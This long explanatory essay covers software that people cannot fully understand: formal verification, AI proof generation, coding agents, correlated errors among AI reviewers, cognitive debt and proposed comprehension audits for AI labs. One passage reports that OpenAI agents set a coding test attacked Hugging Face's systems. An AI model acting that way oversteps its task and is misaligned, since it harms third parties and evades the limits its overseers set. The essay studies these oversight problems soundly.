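Another objection is that the specification may be wrong. Q requires the two shares to add up to the fare but does not mention the half-fare discount, so it would still hold if the student paid everything. Klein and colleagues accepted that a proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want, but replied that a specification is shorter than the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice mistakes in it. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, since the customer may have asked for the wrong thing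 but the developers have at least delivered what it says. Neither reply removes Rosenberg's doubt about tidy programs that come from a confused analysis of the problem.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 faults in three systems that came with proofs. False assumptions caused these faults, mostly at the boundary between proved and unproved code. Proof had narrowed the area where faults occurred, which helps anyone who then examines that area.

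Old software is hard to prove correct because it usually has no specification. Someone who wrote one from the existing code would include its mistakes, and other programs may depend on some of them. Owners can still prove limited properties without a specification, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory. They can also isolate the old code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers used seL4 to divide the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter into compartments. Professional attackers who had full control of one compartment couldn't break out of it. This protected the rest of the helicopter without anyone having to understand the code inside the compartment, but it didn't make that code correct.

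### The US call for a national effort

Government agencies mostly face this last problem, since they depend on old software and on products that other organizations wrote. In *Closing the Software Understanding Gap*, the four US agencies attribute the gap to decades in which investment in producing software outpaced investment in understanding it. Operators rely on suppliers' assurances, lists of components and monitoring, which the agencies consider useful but insufficient for critical systems. One of their examples is a 2007 flight of twelve F-22 fighters from Hawaii to Japan. An onboard computer crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, and navigation, fuel and communication systems failed.

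The agencies ask the government to reconsider its policies, change how it buys software, remove legal obstacles to analysing it and fund research over the long term. They compare the task to the Manhattan Project and the space race. In a footnote, they say software needs investment similar to that provided by the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $11 billion for hardware research and $39 billion in incentives. They expect much of the improvement to come from formal methods and AI. DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that co-wrote the report, says formal verification long seemed hopelessly out of reach but has become more accessible for mainstream use.

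*The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from Sandia National Laboratories, draws on a 2023 workshop with experts from 18 government groups and federally funded research centres. It concludes that the ability to analyse software could improve 10- to 100-fold, and that funding is at least ten times too low. These are the judgements of specialists in the field that would receive the money, and nobody has yet tested them on a large scale.

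The follow-up has mainly been meetings and further appeals. *SUNS Partnership Forum 2025 (SPF-25) Report* (Ghormley and Harrison, 2025) describes a forum in March 2025 at which participants from universities and industry broadly agreed with the diagnosis and proposed a new DARPA programme. It also notes that no government officials took part in the discussions. Later that year, Butera and Lai's *Tackling the National Gap in Software Understanding*, written for CISA, said that manufacturers should design software that independent analysts can examine, and invited experts to help set research priorities. In its April 2026 response, NASA called formal methods and advanced analysis "essential, not optional" and listed ways the report supports its existing goals, but announced no new requirement.

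### Proofs written by AI

If AI can write proofs cheaply, the main practical objection to formal verification becomes much weaker. AI is also easier to trust with this task than with most others, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it.

Language models already get good results when writing small programs with proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded in 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose prover is largely automatic, but only 27% in Lean, where the programmer has to supply more of the proof. Most of the tasks were short exercises.

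The seL4 proofs are a harder test. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on existing proofs and tested it on 660 theorems kept out of the training. It proved 341 of them (51.67%). The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of 340 theorems.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a model with conventional tools. The model suggests the next step of a proof, and the proof assistant tries it. Other tools discard any step that leads to a statement with a counterexample. The search then continues from the most promising point, and an automatic prover attempts whatever is left. This method proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark from seL4. When experts worked with the system, their proof-writing effort fell by 71.1%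 on average.

Both teams worked on a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, and the models were proving theorems that people had already stated and proved. Many of the supporting results were already in the libraries. The remaining theorems are probably harder than average, so the 77.6% success rate probably overstates the share of the work done. The tests also didn't measure the ability to find the right invariants, which took most of the effort in the original project. Larger and newer models may do much better, but these results don't yet show that AI can prove a large patched codebase correct.

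Even if proofs could be written perfectly, people would still be responsible for the specification. An AI could draft it, but somebody would have to read it, because the proof checker cannot verify that it describes what people want. The specification for seL4 is 4,900 lines long, and most old programs do far more than seL4.

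## The view that AI can read the code people cannot

One person would need about a century to read the Linux kernel once. Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on a use and a standard, and people who put their hopes in AI add that it also depends on the reader. A program that no team has time to read may be manageable for an AI that can read millions of lines in days, trace their dependencies and answer questions in plain language. The owners of an old codebase could then ask the AI what the code does instead of rewriting it, proving it correct or finding the people who wrote it.

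An AI system could have helped the railway's third programmer, who couldn't tell which parts of the ticket software used a passenger's age. It could have searched every file in minutes and listed the fare rule, the billing code and the yearly report that leaves out the zeros.

### How a coding agent examines a codebase

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. It combines a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, with ordinary software that lets the model use tools. Earlier coding assistants mainly completed what a programmer was typing. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can also inspect a codebase, run commands and choose its next step based on the results.

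Suppose the railway asks an agent why students have started to travel free. The agent searches the code for words such as "student" and "fare" and opens the few files that contain them. It finds that the machine records an age of 0 for anyone with a college card, and that children under 5 pay nothing. To check that this is the cause, the agent runs the software with a college card and prints the recorded age and the fare. Both are 0, so it reports the cause and the lines responsible.

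The agent may have read only 500 lines to do this. It has to be selective because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers also told Lyu and colleagues that they keep the material they give the agent short, because too much confuses it.

Selective reading has a drawback in large systems. A model that could take in 100,000 lines at once would need 314 readings to cover the Linux kernel's code, and it would have the same difficulty as developers who each read only their own share. The model can reread far faster than they can and carry notes forward, but it has to decide what to note before it knows what will matter.

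### What the AI Cyber Challenge tested

Much of the evidence on AI's ability to read code concerns finding faults. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and repair security flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final in *SoK*. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

Seven systems ran for around 143 hours, each with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. They examined real open-source programs, from a library of 16,000 lines to the network analysis program Wireshark, which has 4.9 million. The organizers had planted flaws in these programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on past ones, so that the models couldn't recall the answers from their training. A system scored points for an input that made the program misbehave, for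 example by crashing, or for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. The organizers could therefore check most claims by running the program.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, including one that the program's maintainers found and fixed independently.

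DARPA reported that the systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code, but the 24 programs that Zhang and colleagues list contain only about 9.6 million. The larger figure probably counts a program again for each challenge that used it; seven challenges used Wireshark, for example. Also, 30 of the 63 planted flaws were in challenges that pointed the systems to a recent change of at most 1,407 lines, so finding them was more like reviewing a patch than searching an old codebase.

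The reported cost of about $152 is per task, which DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as any successful submission, such as a demonstration of a flaw, a patch or a verdict on someone else's warning. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the systems patched. That figure includes the duplicated work of seven competitors, so having one system find and repair a flaw probably costs somewhere between $152 and $8,300.

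The results came partly from running the code. All seven systems used fuzzing, a conventional method that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for failures. Two of them relied entirely on fuzzing to find flaws and used language models in supporting roles, such as suggesting inputs. The other five also had models look for suspicious code directly. A model's guess gave the fuzzer somewhere to start, and running the program showed whether the guess was right.

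The finalists then looked for vulnerabilities in software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 by March 2026, when a bonus scheme ended, and that DARPA had tracked how they dealt with the software's maintainers. The total doesn't show how serious the faults were or how many reports the maintainers accepted. The maintainers' verdict on each report matters more, because they can often tell a real fault from intended behaviour.

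All seven systems missed nine of the planted flaws, and nobody knows how many real ones they missed. The scoring also favoured faults that an automatic check can recognize. The fault that let the students get free tickets would not have counted, because the software printed a valid ticket without crashing. A reader can recognize that fault only by knowing what the railway intended.

### Explaining a part and describing the whole

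Explaining a part of a program means saying what it does and why it is there. The competition indirectly tested whether systems could work out what code does, because a system usually has to find the cause of a flaw to write a patch that removes it without breaking anything else. The systems successfully patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or 80%. But a patch can also pass such a test by working around the cause, as the railway's programmer did when she limited free travel to ages 1 to 4.

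The reasons behind a piece of code are harder to recover. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. Interviewees reported that much of what an agent needs to know about a project exists only in developers' heads. One said they could ask a colleague why code was written a certain way, but "the model has no way to ask". Naur would have expected this, and giving the agent more of the codebase doesn't help because the missing knowledge isn't in the code. In the survey, 83.5% thought it effective to have the agent stop and refer such gaps to a person, but that works only while someone who knows the answer is still there.

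An agent may also fill the gap with a plausible guess. If it documented the railway's fares, it would find that travel is half price at age 0 and free from age 1 to 4, and it might report that the railway has a policy of charging for babies, a claim that fits the code but is false. An AI that documents a bank's old accounting program could make the same mistake with many of the program's rules, because a legal requirement, a manager's preference and a forgotten workaround can look identical in the code. People can check the documentation against the program by running the program, but to check it against the bank's intentions they need records or employees that may no longer be available.

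A true account of the whole system would describe how its parts affect one another and which parts have no effect on each other. Such an account is hard to test. The competition's organizers could score the competing systems because they had planted the flaws themselves, but nobody knows the correct answers for software that nobody understands. Researchers can test an AI on a program that people understand well, but an AI that describes a tidy program correctly may still fail on one that has accumulated decades of patches.

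Teams can get around part of this problem by testing what the account predicts. If an agent says that a new way of storing the age will affect only fares and the college's bill, the railway can make the change in a test copy and compare all the outputs before and after. A difference in any other output proves the account wrong, but finding none shows that it is right only for the cases the railway ran.

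One investigation in 2026 did depend on AI for the larger picture, though it covered a record of events rather than a codebase. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes outside investigators who had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". There was also too much evidence for them to check all of the AI's work.

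### Whether the opacity moves to the reader

Critics can object that when a team can't follow a program and accepts an AI's description of it, the team is trusting a second system it can't understand. Nobody can explain in detail how a large language model arrives at an answer. The model may also change without the team's knowledge. Lyu and colleagues found that a supplier's update can alter an agent's behaviour when its users have changed nothing, and one developer got different scores from two runs of the same version. The ordinary code around the model can be opaque too. Zhang and colleagues note that AI wrote over 90% of the code of one finalist, FuzzingBrain.

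One reply is that people can rely on an AI reader if they can check its answers, as MACSYMA's users could check its answers without knowing its code. But some answers are much harder to check than others. If the agent reports that the billing code uses a passenger's age, the programmer can open the file and confirm it in a minute. To confirm that nothing else uses the age, she would have to repeat the whole search, and she needs to know this before she can safely change how the software stores the age. An AI reader therefore gives good evidence that a connection exists, but much weaker evidence that there are no others.

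Some developers no longer try to follow the explanation. One told Lyu and colleagues that when a fault appears, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The AI then analyses and repairs the fault, and the team runs its regression tests. Such tests can miss a fault, as they did at the railway, where they passed while the students travelled free. The survey's respondents build coding agents themselves, but only 53.9% considered it effective to hand maintenance back to AI this way, the lowest rating of the study's twelve practices.

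Researchers at AI companies describe a similar dependence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon said they have little choice but to ask one copy of OpenAI's model Astra to read what another has produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

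Two people's remarks can't show how common this is, but the amount of work agents do makes it plausible. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Checking all of it would require a person to review about three days of agent output every day, leaving no time for other work.

### Why a second reader may miss the same faults

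If people can't check an AI's work, they can have another AI check it. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. The share of faults that gets past both reviewers is

share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

If two reviewers independently miss 10% of faults each, 10% × 10% = 1% of faults get past both. But if the second misses half of the faults the first missed, 10% × 50% = 5% get past both. Out of 1,000 faults, that is 50 instead of 10.

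Testing the two reviewers separately wouldn't reveal the difference. The second reviewer could miss 50 of the 100 faults that the first missed and 50 of the 900 that the first found. It would still miss 10% overall, the same as an independent reviewer.

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random cases.

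The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, by the formula Knight and Leveson used. The actual number was 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were often subtle. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at a point is 180 degrees when it lies between the other two and 0 degrees when it lies at one end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults affected at least two programs. A common teacher can't explain the shared faults, because in a preliminary analysis each of them appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or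 that testing removes individual slips and leaves the common misconceptions.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. They had concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

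### Shared errors in language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the next million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

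Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. Using a different agent helped only a little. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. Both programs failed in exactly the same cases in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) written by the same agent and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) written by different agents.

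Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting can't correct an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

Larger studies of language models have found the same tendency in answers to exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. When models in the study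 marked one another's answers, they overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Likewise, an AI reviewer will approve a faulty patch if it misreads a requirement in the same way as the AI that wrote the patch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model also gives more weight to another system's error if it is prone to that error itself.

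Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote didn't always select it. These percentages come from exam questions and don't apply directly to code review, though the agents' shared geometrical mistake shows that the problem exists in code too.

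A second check is more useful if it is likely to fail for different reasons from the first. Whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what a model predicted, so the results of the AI Cyber Challenge are easier to trust than an AI's description of a codebase. A person can provide a different kind of check by knowing something that isn't in the code. Two AI models reviewing the patch for ages 1 to 4 could both approve it, since it stops the students travelling free and passes every test. A ticket clerk who has sold tickets to parents with babies would probably see the problem.

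## The view that software should grow no faster than people can understand it

Some researchers and programmers think a team should add a patch only if somebody on the team understands it. If AI writes patches faster than people can understand them, they think the patches should wait. Many teams do the reverse. Developers told Lyu and colleagues that they run AI-written code first, keep going if it works, and knowingly put off understanding it.

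The principle limits how fast a team can add code. Suppose five programmers each spend four hours a day reading new code at 200 lines an hour, a pace at which reviewers can find defects effectively. Together they can read 4,000 lines a day, so their coding agents could add at most that many. If the agents write 10,000 lines a day instead, the unread code grows by 6,000 lines a day, or 1.5 million in a year of 250 working days.

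### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey distinguishes three problems that people easily confuse. Technical debt is in the code. Cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons for the design.

Storey noticed the difference in an entrepreneurship course she taught. By week eight, one student team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. But when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had written none of it down. Their code may also have been messy, so the case doesn't show how much of the trouble came from lost understanding.

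Suppose an agent rewrites the railway's ticket software. The new code stores the college card as a separate fact, every function is short and clearly named, and all the tests pass. One line limits each student to 40 half-fare tickets a month. A year later the college asks for 60. The number is easy to change, but nobody knows whether 40 was a term of the contract, a precaution against resale or the agent's own guess. Nobody knows what happens to the count when a student returns a ticket, either. The railway has almost no technical debt, but it has cognitive debt because nobody can explain how the rule works, and intent debt because nobody recorded the reason for it.

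Either debt can occur without the other. If the reason for a decision is in a document that nobody on the team has read, the team can recover it in an afternoon. If one programmer remembers the reason but never wrote it down, the team can ask her only while she works there. Storey considers intent the hardest to recover, since a team can tidy its code years later but may never find out why somebody made a particular decision.

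She expects AI to reduce technical debt, because it can restructure code and write tests, but to increase the other two. Programmers learn something about the problem by writing even messy code, and they may learn much less if they accept generated code instead.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its present or future work. This definition agrees with Rosenberg's view that comprehension depends on the task. It also makes the principle less demanding than it sounds, because nobody has to know every line of code. But a team can't be sure what it will need to understand for future work.

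### What practitioners propose

Storey wrote in a February 2026 blog post that "velocity without understanding is not sustainable". She suggested that teams require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before releasing it. Many programmers took up the subject. Tavantzis and colleagues, including Storey, reviewed 76 articles, reports and preprints published between February 2025 and September 2026.

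A common proposal is a comprehension gate, which requires a programmer to explain a change before merging it into the shared codebase. In one article in the review, the explanation must cover what the code does in the normal case, how it can fail and why this approach was chosen. Another describes an agent that quizzes the programmer about the code and blocks the change until she can explain it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who chose to follow such a rule, rewriting AI code until it made sense before using it.

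A gate is practical only if the changes are small. One programmer's rule is never to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer covers 400 lines in a two-hour sitting, so a change of 10,000 lines would need 25 sittings. Small changes are also easier to undo separately.

Practitioners also recommend recording what a change is for and what the team assumed and which alternatives it considered. A note saying "age 0 means a college card; nobody buys tickets for babies" would have taken the railway's first programmer a minute to write. The third programmer would have learned what the 0 meant and could have questioned the assumption. Storey warns against having AI write such explanations if nobody on the team works through them, because the team would then appear to understand the system when it doesn't.

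Teams share ownership by rotating responsibility for parts of the system and having developers explain code they didn't write. One article proposes checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file. If each engineer independently has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, the chance of losing both is 4%.

Deleting unused code is an older habit that serves the same purpose, although Tavantzis and colleagues don't list it as a separate practice. If the railway removes 5,000 unused lines, its programmers have 5,000 fewer lines to understand. But they first have to make sure that nothing uses those lines. If they monitored the software for only eleven months, they could wrongly conclude that the code for the yearly report on passengers' ages was unused. Deletion is therefore safest soon after code falls out of use, while someone still knows what it was for.

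### Which practices anyone has tested

Tavantzis and colleagues show that practitioners recommend these measures, but write that researchers still have to evaluate them in real settings. They don't count how often each proposal occurs, because people who write about AI on blogs may not be typical programmers. The 76 sources are also not fully independent. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post, and many of the accounts were responses to it, though the review left out those that only restated her position.

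Some organizations have adopted similar rules. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review named after the practice of building software by prompting an AI, Amazon ran a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviewers and documented approval for changes to around 335 critical systems. The Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted changes and doesn't let an AI sign off on them as a developer. The Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions. These rules show that large projects will accept some delay, but two reviewers can still approve a change without understanding it.

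*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes a way to measure individual understanding that researchers could use to test a comprehension gate. The 35 participants each wrote one short program themselves and produced another with AI. The experimenters then inserted small faults, such as changing a plus to a minus, and recorded how many each person found and how quickly. A company could use the same method to compare teams with and without a gate. Measuring what a team understands about a large system would be harder, because each program in the study was a single function.

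### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Any rule that holds back software until people understand it needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the minimum understanding a person in a particular role needs to oversee and answer for work done with AI.

They divide this understanding into three abilities. Verification means finding errors in an AI's output even when it looks plausible. Reconstruction means working out, under time pressure and without an AI summary, how the output came about and what it depends on. Boundary awareness means recognizing when evidence is missing or a case is too risky to continue, and calling for help. A person needs all three, so a programmer who is excellent at finding errors but never notices when to stop is below the threshold.

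Lin and colleagues want software engineers to keep understanding a system's assumptions, its invariants, how it can fail and why it is structured as it is. They don't expect engineers to memorize the programming language. Their suggested tests include diagnosing a deliberately inserted fault and tracing the causes of a past incident, both without AI help. A team has fallen below the threshold if it can repair AI-written code only by handing it back to the AI.

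Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly instead of declining in proportion to understanding. On ordinary days, the AI makes up for what people have forgotten. When something unusual happens, people have to work out again how the system works, and they can't. More reliable AI doesn't remove this danger, because people get less practice when failures are rare.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't require a sharp threshold. If a team's understanding declines steadily for three years and nobody tests it until an emergency, the collapse will look sudden. Lin and colleagues give no number for the threshold, and they present it as a conceptual framework that needs more work before organizations can use it as a standard. Their tests would be useful even if understanding declines gradually, since a company could set its own minimum.

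### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn the threshold into a procedure for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, people from outside a team test whether its members understand what they have produced. The company would agree in advance to halt the affected work if the team fails. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for advanced AI that includes such a commitment, although nuclear plant operators and pilots already have to pass examinations.

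The auditors choose a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the laboratory trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors may pick it because it is important or new, or because they see warning signs. One such sign is a team producing more code with fewer review comments, a trend Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects. The auditors also choose some contributions at random to track the general level of understanding.

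The auditors study the contribution before telling the team, then schedule a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles an oral thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors may also use AI to prepare, but they must ask questions and judge from their own understanding.

The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that led to both. It also needs to know the main findings and the analysis of results well. It doesn't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the industry generally knows. The standard applies to the team jointly, so each important question needs at least one person who can answer it adequately. If an expert has left, those who continue the work have a limited time to relearn it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two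 months for important systems.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing a less critical gap. A single critical gap means failure. The laboratory must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team shows that it has fixed the problem. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and the laboratory rolls back the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, because people who fear punishment would hide what they don't know.

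Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case drafted with AI. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes on the best. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes any test run that stops early. A colleague who is asked to show where this happens finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody present knows whether one has. The team does not understand an important part of its own system, although its tests and review records were in order.

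In a second fictional case, an engineer can't explain an odd result and gives a faulty argument for ignoring it. The team still passes the comprehension audit because the engineer knows what happened, which causes are possible and what remains unresolved. Such an audit is therefore much narrower than an audit of the software, and a team that understands its product can pass even if the product is bad.

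### What a sample of audits can detect

Auditors can examine only a few contributions. Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random. As with a rare fault in a trial release, the chance of missing every failure is (1 − f)ⁿ if the results are independent, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.992, or a 99% chance. Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many audits other cases require:

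| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small sample can reveal that a laboratory is losing track of much of its work, but it is much less likely to find one particular dangerous gap. If a laboratory makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and only one has such a gap, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. Passing every audit also doesn't prove that failures are rare. If 16% of contributions would fail, all 17 audits would still pass about 5% of the time.

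The formula also assumes that an audit always recognizes a lack of understanding. If an audit recognizes it only half the time, the effective value of f falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits drops from 99% to about 90%.

### Objections to making understanding a condition

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit and that their grading rules are immature. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits with no power to halt anything. One aim is for auditors grading separately to agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, however, it wouldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to detect that they didn't. The organizers could test the audits by including some people who had only just taken over a contribution and should therefore fail.

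The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the laboratory's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which a large AI company can easily supply. A railway with three programmers would struggle to find qualified auditors, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the method may be hard to extend beyond the leading laboratories. The pilot's budget also leaves out a larger loss, which is the software that a team doesn't build because its members are busy understanding what they already have.

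Staff might also rehearse their answers. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder, and in the fictional case only a follow-up exposed the gap. Someone who studies the code the night before understands it better, which helps with the next patch but doesn't make up for having approved the last one without understanding it. Lin and colleagues expect routine checks to turn into box-ticking wherever an organization rewards speed. They recommend asking task-specific questions, and only for new, uncertain or high-stakes work.

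Competition gives companies a reason to weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access have a reason to go along. Bodkin and colleagues propose independent oversight of the auditors, published reports and, eventually, a legal requirement. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand. A legal requirement would help most, because a company that slows down voluntarily falls behind rivals that don't.

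Some practitioners doubt that teams need this understanding at all. Storey reports that they point to managers, who have always had to trust work they don't follow in detail. But a manager can normally ask the employee who did the work to explain it. If an agent did the work and nobody recorded the reasons, there may be no one to ask. The comparison with managers works better for a prototype the team will soon throw away, and some of the articles reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues describe less understanding as acceptable in that case.

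A harder problem is that people can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. The railway's first two programmers could each have explained their own patch, and both patches would probably have passed an audit. The fault came from how those patches combined with a third. Auditors ask how the components of a contribution work together and what it depends on, so they might have noticed the danger if a single contribution had covered all the fare rules. But under the proposal, no one examines how separate contributions across a laboratory affect one another.

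If an auditor had asked the third programmer what else used a passenger's age, she would have had to say she didn't know. A strict auditor would have failed her patch, and the students would have kept travelling free while she searched the rest of the code. Bodkin and colleagues allow a conditional pass when the people who knew the code have left, so she could have released the patch and investigated by a deadline. That is the practical choice, but it lets the system grow before people understand it.

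## Can an audit find what matters in code nobody fully understands?

A comprehension audit tests the people who maintain a program, but most audits examine the software itself, so that a regulator, court or customer can rely on a system someone else built. An auditor may have a few months to study code that its maintainers have been patching for decades. She will rarely understand all of it, and what she can establish depends on the evidence she collects.

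### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the railway's ticket software charges the right fares. She can prove that it has a fault by reading a few lines of the fare rules, which halve the fare when the age is 0. To show that there are no other faults, she would have to read everything that can affect a fare and work out how the parts combine.

She can also test the software by buying 10,000 tickets of the kinds passengers usually buy and counting the wrong fares. She needs to know the correct fares, but not how the code works. This estimates how often the software fails in ordinary use, but it reveals little about cases that ordinary passengers rarely produce.

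Tracing data means following one piece of information, such as a date of birth, to every file and program that receives it. This can show things that checking whether the fare is correct can't, such as whether the railway sends students' dates of birth to the college.

Finally, she can check how the team works: whether a second person reviews each change, whether the regression tests run before every release, and whether anyone keeps a list of known faults. These checks are quick, but they are evidence about the team, and a careful team can still release a bad program.

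Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how little a good development record proves. Suppose a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the auditor started with no opinion about how often it works. She should then expect the next use to succeed with probability

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes out of 98. Few companies have built 98 comparable systems, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two systems are. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and found little progress on this point. Users of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still disagreed about how dependable they could assume a system to be if its makers had followed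 the recommended practices.

### How long a program must run without failing

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below λ, the auditor has to test for so long that a program with a rate of λ would pass only 1% of the time:

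e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t = −ln 0.01 ÷ λ ≈ 4.6/λ.

| Failure rate to rule out | Test time with one copy | Test time with 100 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 6 months | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 53 years | 6 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 5,250 years | 53 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 525,000 years | 5,250 years |

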